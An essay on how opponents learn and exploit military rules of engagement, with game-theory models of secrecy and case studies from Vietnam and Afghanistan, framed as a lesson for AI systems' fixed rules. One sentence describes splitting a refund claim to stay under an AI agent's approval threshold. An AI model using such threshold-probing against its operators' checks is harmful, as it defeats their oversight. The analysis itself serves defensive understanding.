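# How adversaries exploit known rules of engagement, and what this shows about standing rules for AI systems

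## What rules of engagement are and how opponents learn them

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, against whom and how an armed force may use force. Commanders gave such orders long before the phrase existed. Phillips (1993), in *Rules of Engagement*, a Canadian officer's thesis for the US Army's law school, gives the classic example of the command at Bunker Hill in 1775 to hold fire until the whites of the enemy's eyes were visible. Phillips also repeats another scholar's claim that the term arose in Malta in the 1960s. Some of these orders keep soldiers within the law, while others serve policy or convenience. For example, a general may forbid the bombing of a bridge that his own troops will need next month, and a government may want the world to see the other side fire first.

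Rules of engagement tell soldiers what not to attack, and an opponent who knows the rules can try to look like a protected person or object, or stand next to one. An AI system with fixed instructions has the same problem when outsiders read those instructions or infer them from its behavior.

### The law, the orders and the commander's policy

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds every side in a war, and anyone can read it. Forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality also forbids any attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

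Rules of engagement can be much stricter than that law but never looser, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a reference work for the armed forces of any country. They can, for example, ban every attack with foreseeable collateral damage. Governments usually keep the rules secret. Command policy ranks below them, and its most important form is the tactical directive, in which a senior commander tells troops how to interpret the rules they already have. *Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) describes such directives on night raids, air strikes and checkpoints in Afghanistan, the best known of which dates from 2009. Parts of these directives were unclassified.

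The US rules for Iraq in 2005 show how far orders can depart from the law. *Rules stop U.S. entering mosques* (Waterman, 2008) reports that American troops could return fire at a mosque that enemy fighters were using, or call in an air strike on it. They could not enter it, even during a firefight, without approval from a senior regional commander in coordination with two Iraqi ministries. When troops were not in contact with the enemy, the secretary of defense had to personally approve any strike with a 10 percent chance of causing 30 or more civilian casualties. Neither the threshold of 30 nor the restriction on entry comes from the Geneva Conventions. An insurgent who had read only the treaties would have guessed correctly that the Americans might shoot back at a mosque, but would not have known that they needed special approval to enter it.

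### A car at a checkpoint

Most of what follows depends on two terms, "hostile act" and "hostile intent". *Rules of Engagement* (2020), the chapter on the subject in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the authorities have designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Either one permits a unit to use force in self-defense, whatever other restrictions its mission carries. Under the definition, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", which leaves much to the individual soldier's judgment.

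Suppose a car drives toward a US checkpoint in Iraq. If somebody inside starts shooting, that is a hostile act and the soldiers may shoot back. If the car keeps coming, they have to judge the driver's intent by warning him and watching what he does. A sergeant who served in Iraq told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that his unit would point their weapons' lasers at the ground in front of the car, then at the windshield, then fire a warning shot off to the side, then fire into the engine block, and finally into the windshield.

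The soldiers use the sequence to test the driver, but drivers can also learn the rule from it. An attacker who has watched it a few times knows that lasers come before bullets, and roughly how far he can drive in between.

Ordinary drivers know much less. An officer told the clinic that nine times out of ten the people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". Other interviewees recalled faulty brakes, a loud radio and a driver rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An Army lawyer described how soldiers nonetheless interpret a car that speeds on after a warning shot: "they know my rules, they are purposefully violating them". An attacker who has studied the rule may well know it better than the civilians it exists to protect, who may not know there is one.

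Soldiers may sometimes attack an opponent because of who he is rather than what he is doing. Once US authorities declare a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members on sight unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Behaving peacefully then doesn't protect an opponent whom the soldiers recognize, so he has much to gain by passing for somebody else.

The threshold also differs between allies. Gaston (2017) found that most European states base self-defense on domestic law and interpret it narrowly, which limits how their soldiers may respond to ambiguous threats. A Human Rights Watch analyst told Waterman that most US allies in Afghanistan could engage a person only if he was firing on them, while the American standard was hostile intent. Insurgents in that war therefore faced different thresholds depending on which country's troops they met.

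### How opponents find out

The easiest way for opponents to learn the rules is to read them. Treaties are public, and states also publish a good deal of their own guidance. When the US Department of Defense announced an update to its *Law of War Manual*, it described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The core of the American standing rules of engagement, including the definitions of hostile act and hostile intent, is also unclassified. When the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, the censors left those definitions in but removed the examples. In the part on operations at sea, for instance, one line breaks off after "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when".

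The deletion hides less than it seems to, because Cole and colleagues have published a generic list of signs of hostile intent: aiming weapons, flying an attack profile, closing to within weapon release range, illuminating a ship with targeting radar, and preparing to lay mines. The American version remains secret, and presumably fills in the distances and radar types.

Sometimes a state wants its opponent to know the rule, because a threat deters only those who know about it. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, France announced that its warships, when answering a distress call, would fire on forces that refused to stop attacking a neutral merchant ship. Phillips also describes a case from the Falklands War of 1982. An Argentine Boeing 707 was shadowing the British fleet, and Admiral Woodward's rules did not let him shoot it down. He tried to get his headquarters to leak word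 that he now had permission, hoping the rumor would keep the plane away. To his surprise, headquarters granted him the permission.

Rules also become public against a government's wishes, as when WikiLeaks posted the 2005 Iraq rules in February 2008. The Cato Institute's *War Rules* notes that much of the 27-page document was unclassified despite its "secret" label. The rules had probably changed by the time they leaked. Military officials had told the Human Rights Watch analyst that the casualty threshold was now below 30, but would not say how far below. Readers of the leak therefore had an outdated number, but they still learned that a threshold existed and that strikes above it had to wait for approval from Washington.

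Opponents may also learn the rules by watching. StrategyPage's *Enemy Exploits the Rules of Engagement* (2007) asserts that fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan worked out the approximate rules "by observation and experience", and that militant websites remarked on the American concern for civilian casualties. This short, unsigned commentary quotes none of those websites, so it is weak evidence that the learning took place. The mechanism is plausible enough, since a force applies its rules in full view of the people it applies them to.

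Opponents can learn the rules faster by probing, which means committing small acts on purpose to see what they provoke. Suppose the soldiers at the checkpoint always fire their warning shot at the same distance, somewhere within 200 meters. An opponent who can send cars tests 100 meters first, then 50 or 150 depending on the result, and so on. Each car halves the uncertainty, and after five he knows the distance to within about 6 meters. Real probes are messier, and the drivers may die. States can run them more safely. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Phillips recounts, an Iraqi MiG-25 flew six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia and turned back when American fighters had locked on and were ready to fire. The American commander then reminded his staff that he did not want to start the war over a single aircraft. The pilot may have strayed, but if Iraq sent him as a probe, it learned that a plane could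 fly that far in and turn back without being fired on.

### Why secrecy only delays the learning

Classifying the rules prevents opponents from simply reading them and forces them to use methods that take more time and may get their own people killed. Phillips writes that descriptions of hostile intent and of the permitted responses would "be of great use to an adversary", and Cole and colleagues report that almost all of their reviewers thought real rules must be classified.

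A rule of engagement has to be simple enough for a frightened nineteen-year-old to apply. *Rules of Engagement* calls for drafters to make the rules "understandable, memorable, and applicable", avoid heavy qualification, and condense them onto unclassified pocket cards meant for "the widest distribution possible". An observer can reconstruct rules this simple from a modest number of incidents. Much of the content is also public, since the law sets a public upper limit on what soldiers may do and self-defense sets a mostly public lower one. The opponent only has to find out where between the two the current orders lie.

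A force can change its rules. The handbook suggests printing new cards in a different color, then collecting and destroying the old ones. Cole and colleagues want commanders to reassess the rules as the enemy's tactics change. Secrecy helps most when the rules change faster than opponents can learn them. How fast opponents learn is unknown; StrategyPage says only that it happens "over time".

A standing rule, which is fixed in advance and settles a class of cases without fresh review of each, is at a disadvantage here because opponents can observe it for years. The American standing rules of engagement took effect in June 2005, remain "in effect until rescinded", and were still the current edition fifteen years later, when the Army's lawyers printed their 2020 handbook.

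A rule is publicly inferable if outsiders can read it or work it out from behavior, whether or not it is officially secret. A rule's age helps, but outsiders also need to see the trigger and the response. Everyone on the road can see how far a car is from a barrier, that a building is a mosque, or that a soldier has fired a warning shot, but they can't see an intelligence report that raises a sentry's suspicions. Different units also have to apply the rule the same way, or observers learn only the habits of one platoon. The American drafters left some room for judgment: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". This makes the rule harder for outsiders to infer, but also harder for civilians to obey, and the Harvard clinic blames the vagueness of the hostile-intent rule for some of the civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan.

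### Exploiting a rule and merely benefiting from it

Opponents who have learned a rule have repeatedly exploited it in at least four ways. They can use civilians as human shields, so that an attack would break the proportionality rule or need a senior officer's approval. They can fight from a protected site such as a hospital, a school or a place of worship. They can harass a force without committing a hostile act, for instance by steering a ship into the middle of its formation. At sea, they can also use gray-zone tactics, which are forms of coercion kept below the level that would normally bring a military response, often with coast guard or fishing vessels instead of warships.

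An opponent exploits a rule when he acts differently because of it. If the rule spares him while he does what he would have done anyway, he benefits from it but doesn't exploit it. Counting every time a rule held back fire and an enemy escaped would include both kinds of case. For example, an insurgent who sleeps at home with his family benefits from a limit on civilian casualties, but he would sleep there without it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to change the rule, because loosening it might bring an exploiter out from among the civilians, but it would kill this insurgent's family without changing where he sleeps.

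Soldiers' complaints that the enemy "uses our rules against us" usually show that the enemy benefited from a rule, but only assume that it knew the rule and acted on it. Better evidence would be a captured order or training manual that mentions the rule, or a change in behavior that follows a change in the rule and ends when the rule does. Woodward's rumor could have tested this by accident. If the 707 had stopped coming once Argentina heard that the British might shoot, that would suggest its earlier flights had relied on British restraint. The plane did appear again, but it is unclear from Phillips's account whether Argentina had heard anything by then.

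Another clue that a side is exploiting its opponent's restraint is that the tactic weakens its own forces. During the Gulf War, Iraq parked fighter aircraft beside the ancient Temple at Ur. Phillips offers two possible motives, that Iraq hoped the temple would shield the planes or that it hoped a damaged temple would weaken the coalition. Either way, the move took the planes out of the war, so the coalition left them alone. It is hard to see why Iraq would have put them there except because of the coalition's scruples. This was very probably exploitation, but of publicly known restraint, since Iraq needed no secret document to know that its enemies would hesitate to bomb a famous antiquity.

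Where a rule has a sharp threshold, behavior may also bunch just short of it. People testing the guards at a checkpoint would tend to stop just outside the line, while careless drivers should stop at all distances, some of them far too close. In Afghanistan, where thresholds varied among the troops, the same fighters may have carried weapons openly in front of troops who had to wait for incoming fire and hidden them from troops who could act on hostile intent. If so, they were probably responding to the rules, although the Americans and their allies also differed in their equipment and in the districts they patrolled, which could also explain the behavior.

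## Formal models: when a known rule is exploited and when secrecy helps

Formal models show what an opponent could gain by exploiting a known rule, and under what assumptions a force does better to publish its rule than to hide it. They can't show that any real opponent has exploited a rule. Most of these models come from the study of international crises, traffic policing and credit scoring, so they need some adapting before they apply to a checkpoint or a warship.

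### Slices too small to fight over

In *The Art of Commitment*, an essay on Cold War deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child told by his parent not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and starts wading, a little deeper each time. He never does anything much worse than what his parent let pass a minute earlier, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The child is using salami tactics, which means gaining an objective in steps that are each too small to provoke the threatened response.

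Salami tactics work because every commitment has a threshold below which nobody enforces it. Schelling points out that no government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Since the threshold is usually unclear, an opponent can look for it by probing. He stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if he meets resistance, he claims that it was an accident or that nobody authorized it. If he meets none, he has a precedent and does it again on a larger scale. A customer can similarly split one large refund claim into several, each small enough for an AI agent to approve without review.

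*Salami Tactics* (2021) models the idea as a game with two moves. First, a state decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, which means taking something without its rival's consent and leaving the rival to accept the result or try to reverse it. The rival then decides whether to retaliate, by war or by milder means such as sanctions. A rational rival retaliates only if the influence it expects to save, now and later, is worth more than what it would lose by retaliating.

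For example, suppose an aggressor takes five islands from a rival, one a year. Each island is worth 10 to the rival, which would lose 30 by retaliating. If the rival considers each island separately, it will never give up 30 to recover 10, and it will lose 50 in total. If it had known at the start that it would lose all five, and that retaliating once would stop the aggressor, it would have fought for the first.

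The aggressor therefore wants his rival to believe that each slice is the last, while he expects to take more. In the model, he is also more likely to try when the seizure is easy and hard to undo. Even a failed attempt helps him, because it reveals how much the rival cares. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, territory also determines each side's odds of winning a war. The defender's odds therefore fall with each slice it gives up, yet the equilibrium still resembles salami tactics.

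In these models, the defender decides case by case whether to respond. Rules of engagement partly settle that decision in advance, which can help. A sentry with orders to stop every car at a line doesn't consider whether a particular car is worth the trouble. But the same orders also determine what he won't respond to, and an opponent who knows them can do any of those things without drawing a response.

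### Where a red line leaves room

The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as contests of this kind, in which the defender sets red lines and the challenger tries to take as much as possible without crossing them or openly firing on the other side. His later talk, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), illustrates how a fait accompli differs from an ordinary threat. A gunman who wants a rich man's wallet can shoot him, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back.

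*Advancing without Attacking* (2018) applies the idea to the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, in which each side took an action that the other could stop only by using force first. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without firing on anyone, so the Western powers would have had to shoot first to reopen them. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviets would then have had to shoot down a transport plane to enforce the blockade.

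An unclear boundary is the most obvious weakness in a red line. Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. That fits the theory, but states mostly quarrel over places whose ownership is unclear, so many land grabs would happen there even if nobody paid attention to red lines.

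A line can also be clear but cover too little. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, ask what a state can still do when others threaten to punish it for enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A red line at testing, for instance, leaves the state free to build a bomb as long as it doesn't test it. A red line at "hostile act" has the same weakness, since a boat can obstruct a warship for hours without attacking it. Adding "hostile intent" covers more conduct but makes the boundary unclear again.

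Other lines fail because the defender can't tell who crossed them, or has nobody there to respond. Schelling describes the communist states' "volunteers" as an effort to "sneak under the fence rather than climb over it". *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), an interview in which a US Army officer discusses Altman's data, reports that most faits accomplis since 1990 took place in territory without a garrison. The usual remedy is a tripwire, a small force that an invader would have to attack. But Slack's dissertation on tripwires finds that they deter open war while motivated attackers turn to methods that don't trigger them.

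A clear public statement of the line fixes only the first of these faults, the unclear boundary. Altman warns that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea". Under such a policy, the opponent knows exactly how far he can go.

### How common are faits accomplis?

Altman's data, as Colas reports them, contain 65 land grabs since 1945 and only four attempts to absorb a whole state by force. Altman also counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, only one of which, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. Small seizures therefore seem fairly common and often safe for the side that attempts them, though Colas adds that a vigorous military response is often enough to make one fail.

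Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, accepts the data but thinks American planners read too much into them. Most of the cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land in long-running disputes between neighbors. He argues that if adversaries had a strategy of seizing territory from American allies in this way, they would regularly challenge US commitments, and they don't.

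Kofman is probably right about large invasions, such as a Russian conquest of the Baltic states. His evidence is less damaging to the theory of red lines, because an opponent looking for weak places in a line would choose empty islands and vague borders over treaty allies with American troops on their soil. But an opponent who didn't care about red lines and wanted land he had always claimed would often choose the same places. The counts can't distinguish these two kinds of opponent. Only records of what leaders knew and discussed could.

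### Few patrols and many patrols

Schelling suggested that defenders who can't make every line clear could acquire a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, so that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" partly substitutes for a reliable tripwire. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, by the economist Edward Lazear (2004), works out how the amount of enforcement determines whether it should be predictable or unpredictable.

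His model has Z miles of road and G police patrols, each covering one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if a patrol catches him. When the police place the patrols at random and keep the locations secret, the chance of meeting one on any mile is G/Z, so the expected fine is KG/Z. Drivers speed if this is less than V. Since every mile is alike, they speed everywhere or nowhere.

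When the police announce the locations, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled miles, provided that K is greater than V, and speed on all the others. When the police keep the locations secret, drivers obey everywhere if KG/Z is greater than V and nowhere if it is less. Announcing is therefore better when there are fewer than VZ/K patrols, and secrecy is better when there are more.

With 100 miles of road, a gain of 2 per mile and a fine of 10, the switch comes at 2 × 100 / 10 = 20 patrols.

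| Patrols | Expected fine per mile if secret | Miles obeyed if secret | Miles obeyed if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | drivers are indifferent | 20 |
| 30 | 3 | 100 | 30 |

With 10 patrols, the police can do better still by revealing only part of the plan. They announce that all 10 will be somewhere on a particular 49-mile stretch, but not where. A driver on that stretch has a 10 in 49 chance of meeting a patrol on each mile, so the expected fine is about 2.04, slightly more than he gains by speeding, and he obeys on all 49 miles. Lazear's more general model allows for such partial disclosure. He gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada.

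### The speed limit and the patrols

Throughout Lazear's model, drivers know the speed limit, the penalty for breaking it and how likely they are to meet a patrol, and the police keep only the patrols' locations secret.

A secret rule of engagement can resemble either a secret police patrol plan or a secret speed limit, depending on who is approaching the checkpoint. An attacker already knows that the soldiers don't want him to blow it up, and he wants to know which of his movements will make them shoot. An ordinary driver is willing to obey and needs to know where to stop. Keeping the rule secret withholds this information from the attacker, but it also keeps ordinary drivers from knowing how to comply.

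Even as enforcement, a standing rule differs from Lazear's patrols because it stays the same. His police can draw new locations daily, so drivers can't use yesterday's locations to predict today's. If the police parked on the same 10 miles every day, drivers would soon learn which ones, as if the police had announced them. Lazear's drivers also run some risk on every mile, whereas an opponent who has found a threshold and stays below it runs hardly any.

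So Lazear's argument for secrecy applies to the parts of an operation that a force can vary, such as where it sets up roadblocks and which cars it searches. It doesn't support hiding the line at which a driver must stop.

### Hiding the line itself

Computer scientists have studied that second kind of secrecy as strategic classification. A decision-maker sorts people by features it can observe, and they change those features, at some cost, to get the decision they want. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a bank deciding whom to give a loan. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so he will spend up to 2 to be accepted instead of rejected. The bank knows this and takes it into account when choosing its rule.

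Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose honest credit score is at least 60, and anyone can inflate his score by up to 10 points before it stops being worthwhile. If the bank publishes a bar of 60, everybody from 50 up gets a loan. So it publishes a bar of 70. Applicants between 60 and 70 inflate their scores to exactly 70 and pass, while those below 60 can't reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, but many applicants waste time opening extra credit cards.

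Now the bank hides the bar, and applicants work out from their friends' results that it is probably 68. A good borrower with a score of 63 inflates it to 68, and the bank turns him down. Another with a score of 69 thinks he has already passed, does nothing, and is also turned down. Because the guess is two points too low, the bank loses every good borrower between 60 and 70, and it doesn't keep out any bad borrower whom the public bar would have let in.

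Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. They prove that a small disagreement between the guess and the rule can grow into a large one, because people who game a rule cluster at its boundary, where a slight misjudgment matters most. They also give a condition under which the price of opacity is certain to be positive. In their experiments with a large set of loan requests, secrecy did the most harm to users with few social connections, who could learn from fewer other people's results. Similarly, a farmer who rarely passes a checkpoint has less chance to learn its rules than an attacker who has watched it for a week.

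Secrecy can also help the bank. Suppose it had left its bar at 60, with no allowance for gaming. Publishing the bar would let in all the bad borrowers from 50 up. If the bank instead hid the bar and applicants guessed 58, they would inflate their scores to 58 and fail. A force whose rules assume that everybody behaves honestly may therefore benefit from keeping them secret, though it might benefit more from writing better ones.

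Ghalme and colleagues consider a single fixed rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) let the decision-maker revise the rule as people arrive one by one, much as a university changes its admission cutoff from year to year. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how slowly they forget those earlier rules.

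In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1−γ) or k, depending on the circumstances. The first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second, k, is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. For example, if five kinds of vehicle, including taxis, can look like a taxi, and no other appearance is available to more than five kinds, k is 5.

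These are worst-case bounds, so they show that secrecy can multiply mistakes, not that it usually does. Shao and colleagues consider only decision-makers who don't randomize. They also assume that some rule would sort everybody correctly if people knew it, but no stopping distance separates every bomber from every driver with bad brakes. Still, the result complicates the advice to change secret rules faster than opponents can learn them, because harmless drivers also learn from past encounters and will keep obeying the old rule after each change.

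### When uncertainty deters

Secrecy looks better in models where gaming a rule has a high cost, which the person bears before he knows whether it will work. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which passing is worth 1 to an unqualified applicant and a disguise costs him 0.75. If he knows that the disguise works, he uses it. But if the decision-maker reveals only that it uses either this rule or a stricter one that would reject him in any disguise, and he considers the two equally likely, the disguise is worth only 0.5 to him, so he doesn't use it. The qualified applicant passes without a disguise.

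Cohen and colleagues conclude that revealing part of the rule is sometimes the best policy. A company might tell job candidates that it will ask about lists and binary trees, two basic programming topics, without revealing the questions. Honest candidates then know what to study, but those who planned to memorize the answers don't know enough to do so.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, find a similar benefit in the workplace. An employer wants an employee to do two tasks, but only the employee knows which is easier for him. If she publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, he puts too much of his effort into the easier one. So she commits to tossing a coin to decide which task pays more, and doesn't tell him the result until he has finished.

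If the better-paid task earns 10 per unit and the other 2, an employee who works only on the easy task gets either 10 or 2 for each unit. One who divides his work evenly averages 6 per unit whichever task pays more. A person who dislikes risk will move toward the even split, but he also dislikes whatever risk remains, so the employer has to pay him more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than one that hides which task pays more if the employee's dislike of risk is too weak, if he has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer doesn't care enough about getting both tasks done.

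Ederer and colleagues and Ghalme and colleagues reach seemingly contradictory results because they model different kinds of secrecy. In the first model, the employee knows both possible pay schemes and the odds of each. The employer hides only which scheme was randomly chosen, and the employee can't work that out from last month's pay. In the second, the bank hides a fixed cutoff, which applicants can partly reconstruct from past decisions. Both results are compatible with publishing the rule and the odds of a check while hiding who will be checked.

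Random crackdowns differ again, because the police announce them. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) imagine 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two halves apart. If they check at random, everybody faces a 50 percent chance of being checked, so 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, they deter the brown-eyed would-be criminals and only 25 people commit crimes.

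The crackdown is random because the choice of brown eyes is arbitrary. It works because moderate checking deters hardly anyone in this population, while intensive checking deters everybody. Where each extra check deters fewer people than the last, the police should spread their checks evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to announced speed controls in Belgium. Field trials can test the broader claim that predictable enforcement sometimes works better.

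### An enemy who wants to do harm

Lazear's drivers speed to get home a little sooner, and a fine can deter them because it is worse for them than the delay. No number of patrols will deter an attacker who expects to die, so patrols can only catch him. If he picks one of the 100 miles at random, 10 secret patrols have a one in ten chance of catching him. Announcing their locations reduces that chance to zero because he'll go around them. The earlier advice to announce patrol locations when patrols are few is therefore wrong for this kind of attacker.

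Lazear finds the same reversal in his tax-audit model. When auditors are few, announcing which items they will check deters more fraud, but keeping quiet brings in more money, because everybody cheats and some are caught and fined. An army that mainly wants to intercept attackers is like a treasury that mainly wants revenue.

Some opponents may welcome the punishment, as Iraq may have done when it parked aircraft beside the temple at Ur. An insurgent who expects a civilian death to bring him recruits gains from the soldiers' response, so making that response more likely encourages him. The model in *Salami Tactics* describes an aggressor who wants to avoid escalation, so it doesn't fit this insurgent. It fits a government that sends its coast guard to a disputed reef much better.

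Announced enforcement is also less useful when enemies can move. Eeckhout and colleagues state that their crackdowns work only if criminals can't easily switch between groups, as when the groups are defined by eye color. A bomber can take another road or wait for another day. In Lazear's example, 10 miles where drivers obey the law are better than none, but a bomber needs only one of the other 90. Visible, predictable protection makes more sense at the few targets the enemy most wants to hit, because sending him elsewhere is a gain.

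In strategic classification, whether secrecy helps depends largely on who else has to obey the rule. In the loan example, the harm from secrecy falls entirely on good borrowers. At a checkpoint where nearly all the drivers are harmless, a secret rule can confuse many harmless people, and soldiers who misread them may kill them. A warship that faces only an enemy's navy has few harmless bystanders to confuse, so it has more reason to keep its thresholds secret.

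Ghalme and colleagues also count every mistake equally, although letting one truck bomb through may be far worse than turning away a hundred taxis. Their loan applicants stop gaming the rule when doing so costs more than the loan is worth, but an enemy with a large budget can buy a real ambulance. A rule strict enough to stop him would also stop ambulances carrying patients.

Uncertainty also deters a commander less when he risks other people's lives. He may not mind risk much, and in the model of Ederer and colleagues opacity then loses its advantage. Fighters who already live among civilians give up almost nothing by disguising themselves, so even a small chance that the disguise works makes it worthwhile. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, a disguise that reduced the payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.75 would still be worthwhile at even odds.

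An enemy can also learn by probing, which Shao and colleagues leave out. Their applicants wait to see what earlier rules were. Once an enemy has found a hidden threshold, keeping it secret misleads mainly the civilians around him.

Schelling's random booby trap remains an option because it doesn't depend on hiding a fixed line. Soldiers can lawfully search about one car in ten, chosen at random, or move a roadblock overnight. But they can't shoot an occasional driver who has shown no hostile intent just to stay unpredictable, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians. A force can therefore vary its searches, patrols and surveillance freely, but it has much less room to be unpredictable about when it opens fire.

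## Soldiers' accounts and military records from Vietnam and Afghanistan

American pilots over North Vietnam in the 1960s and American troops in Afghanistan after 2009 both complained that the enemy was using their own rules against them. The rules over North Vietnam were mostly geographic limits, while those in Afghanistan were mostly about which people and houses soldiers had to spare.

### The circles around Hanoi and Haiphong

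The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. *The Rules of Defeat* (Drake, 1992), a US Air Force officer's thesis, describes two circles around Hanoi, the capital. Pilots could not fly over the inner circle, which had a 10-mile radius, and only the White House could approve an attack there. The outer circle had a 30-mile radius. Pilots could fly over it, but they could not attack anything inside until 1966, and after that they could attack only targets named in their orders. Haiphong, the main port, had smaller circles of 4 and 10 miles, and a buffer zone 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border.

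Some targets were off limits everywhere, including dams, locks, fishing boats and populated areas. At first, pilots could attack a surface-to-air missile site only if it had fired on them, and they could not attack one that was still under construction. One pilot attacked an unfinished site after guns near it shot at him. The Air Force grounded him and brought court-martial charges, but he was shot down and killed before the case could go ahead.

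President Lyndon Johnson imposed most of the limits largely because China had intervened in the Korean War and he feared that it or the Soviet Union would enter the Vietnam War. The same fear kept B-52 bombers to a very limited role over North Vietnam, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history. Johnson also wanted to save money for his domestic programs, and he did not want a superpower to be seen flattening a small, poor country. Parks (1982), a specialist in the law of war, found that officers at military staff colleges confused the limits with that law, and pointed out that most of the limits did not come from it.

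### What North Vietnam kept inside the lines

By Drake's figures, more than 85 percent of North Vietnam's war supplies came in by sea through Haiphong, where crews unloaded ships around the clock. The number of missile sites in the country rose from 15 in 1965 to 270 at the end of 1967, and the North Vietnamese concentrated them in the protected area around Hanoi and Haiphong, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*. Intelligence photographs showed streets lined with war supplies that the pilots' rules barred them from attacking, although the law of war would have allowed it.

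Much of this would have happened without any rule. Haiphong was the main port before American officials drew a circle around it, and any government that expects air raids will defend its capital. North Vietnam benefited from the circles, but it may not have changed its behavior because of them.

The traffic on the roads is better evidence of exploitation. Pilots constantly reported seeing trucks outside the protected areas race back inside to safety, so the drivers must have known roughly where the boundaries were. Railway crews held large numbers of cars in the prohibited areas by day, then ran them across the short gaps between those areas at night or in bad weather. The night runs exploited the fact that American fighters could hardly bomb in the dark, but the daytime parking is what one would expect from crews who were exploiting the rules.

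Until early 1967, American crews looking for a fight had to wait for North Vietnam's MiG fighters to take off and attack first. One pilot explained that the North Vietnamese could exploit this rule by waiting at the end of the runway until the Americans approached, then taking off and making a single turn to come out in firing position behind the last planes in the formation.

The North Vietnamese could do all of this without a copy of the rules. A circle 30 miles in radius covers about 2,800 square miles, and the people inside would soon notice that no bombs were falling there. General Joseph Moore, who commanded the Second Air Division, said that the enemy could often tell what the next targets would be from American newspapers, public announcements and earlier attacks. The troops had left many barracks by the time the planes arrived.

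The Americans had more trouble with the rules than their enemy did, because pilots had to get every detail right while enemy truck drivers needed only a rough outline. The Air Force chief of staff thought a crew needed a five-page flip chart to keep track of the rules for Laos alone, and some pilots relied on controllers to tell them when they were about to break one.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from American pilots and commanders, many of whom blamed the rules for the loss of their friends. Drake quotes no North Vietnamese order or memoir that mentions the circles. He does quote General Vo Nguyen Giap's remark that the only rule in war is to win, but this is evidence of Giap's attitude, not of what he knew.

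The North Vietnamese handled their oil as if they didn't trust the circles to last. By the time American planes first bombed Hanoi, in the summer of 1966, North Vietnam had already begun to disperse its oil from tanks into drums and cans, which it kept in caves, rice paddies and old bomb craters. It had watched the bombing move north for more than a year and had apparently guessed that Hanoi would be bombed too.

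North Vietnamese air defenses shot down 1,096 American aircraft during the campaign, and Drake blames many of the losses on rules that gave those defenses time to grow. In July 1965, when there were still few missile sites, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote a draft memorandum proposing to mine Haiphong and destroy the airfields and missile sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed much the same program, according to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Johnson left the sanctuaries in place despite these proposals.

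Drake dislikes the rules but doubts that lifting them would have won the war. Communist forces in South Vietnam needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the country, while North Vietnam was importing about 5,700 tons a day. Bombers would have had to stop more than 99 percent of those imports to leave the forces in the South short of supplies.

### A directive that anyone could read

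In Afghanistan, much of the restraint on the use of force was public from the start. NATO's spokesman presented a tactical directive by General David McKiernan at a press briefing in January 2009, according to NATO (2009). In May, an American air raid in Farah province killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009). General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, in June. He issued a tighter directive at the start of July, and NATO released parts of it on July 6.

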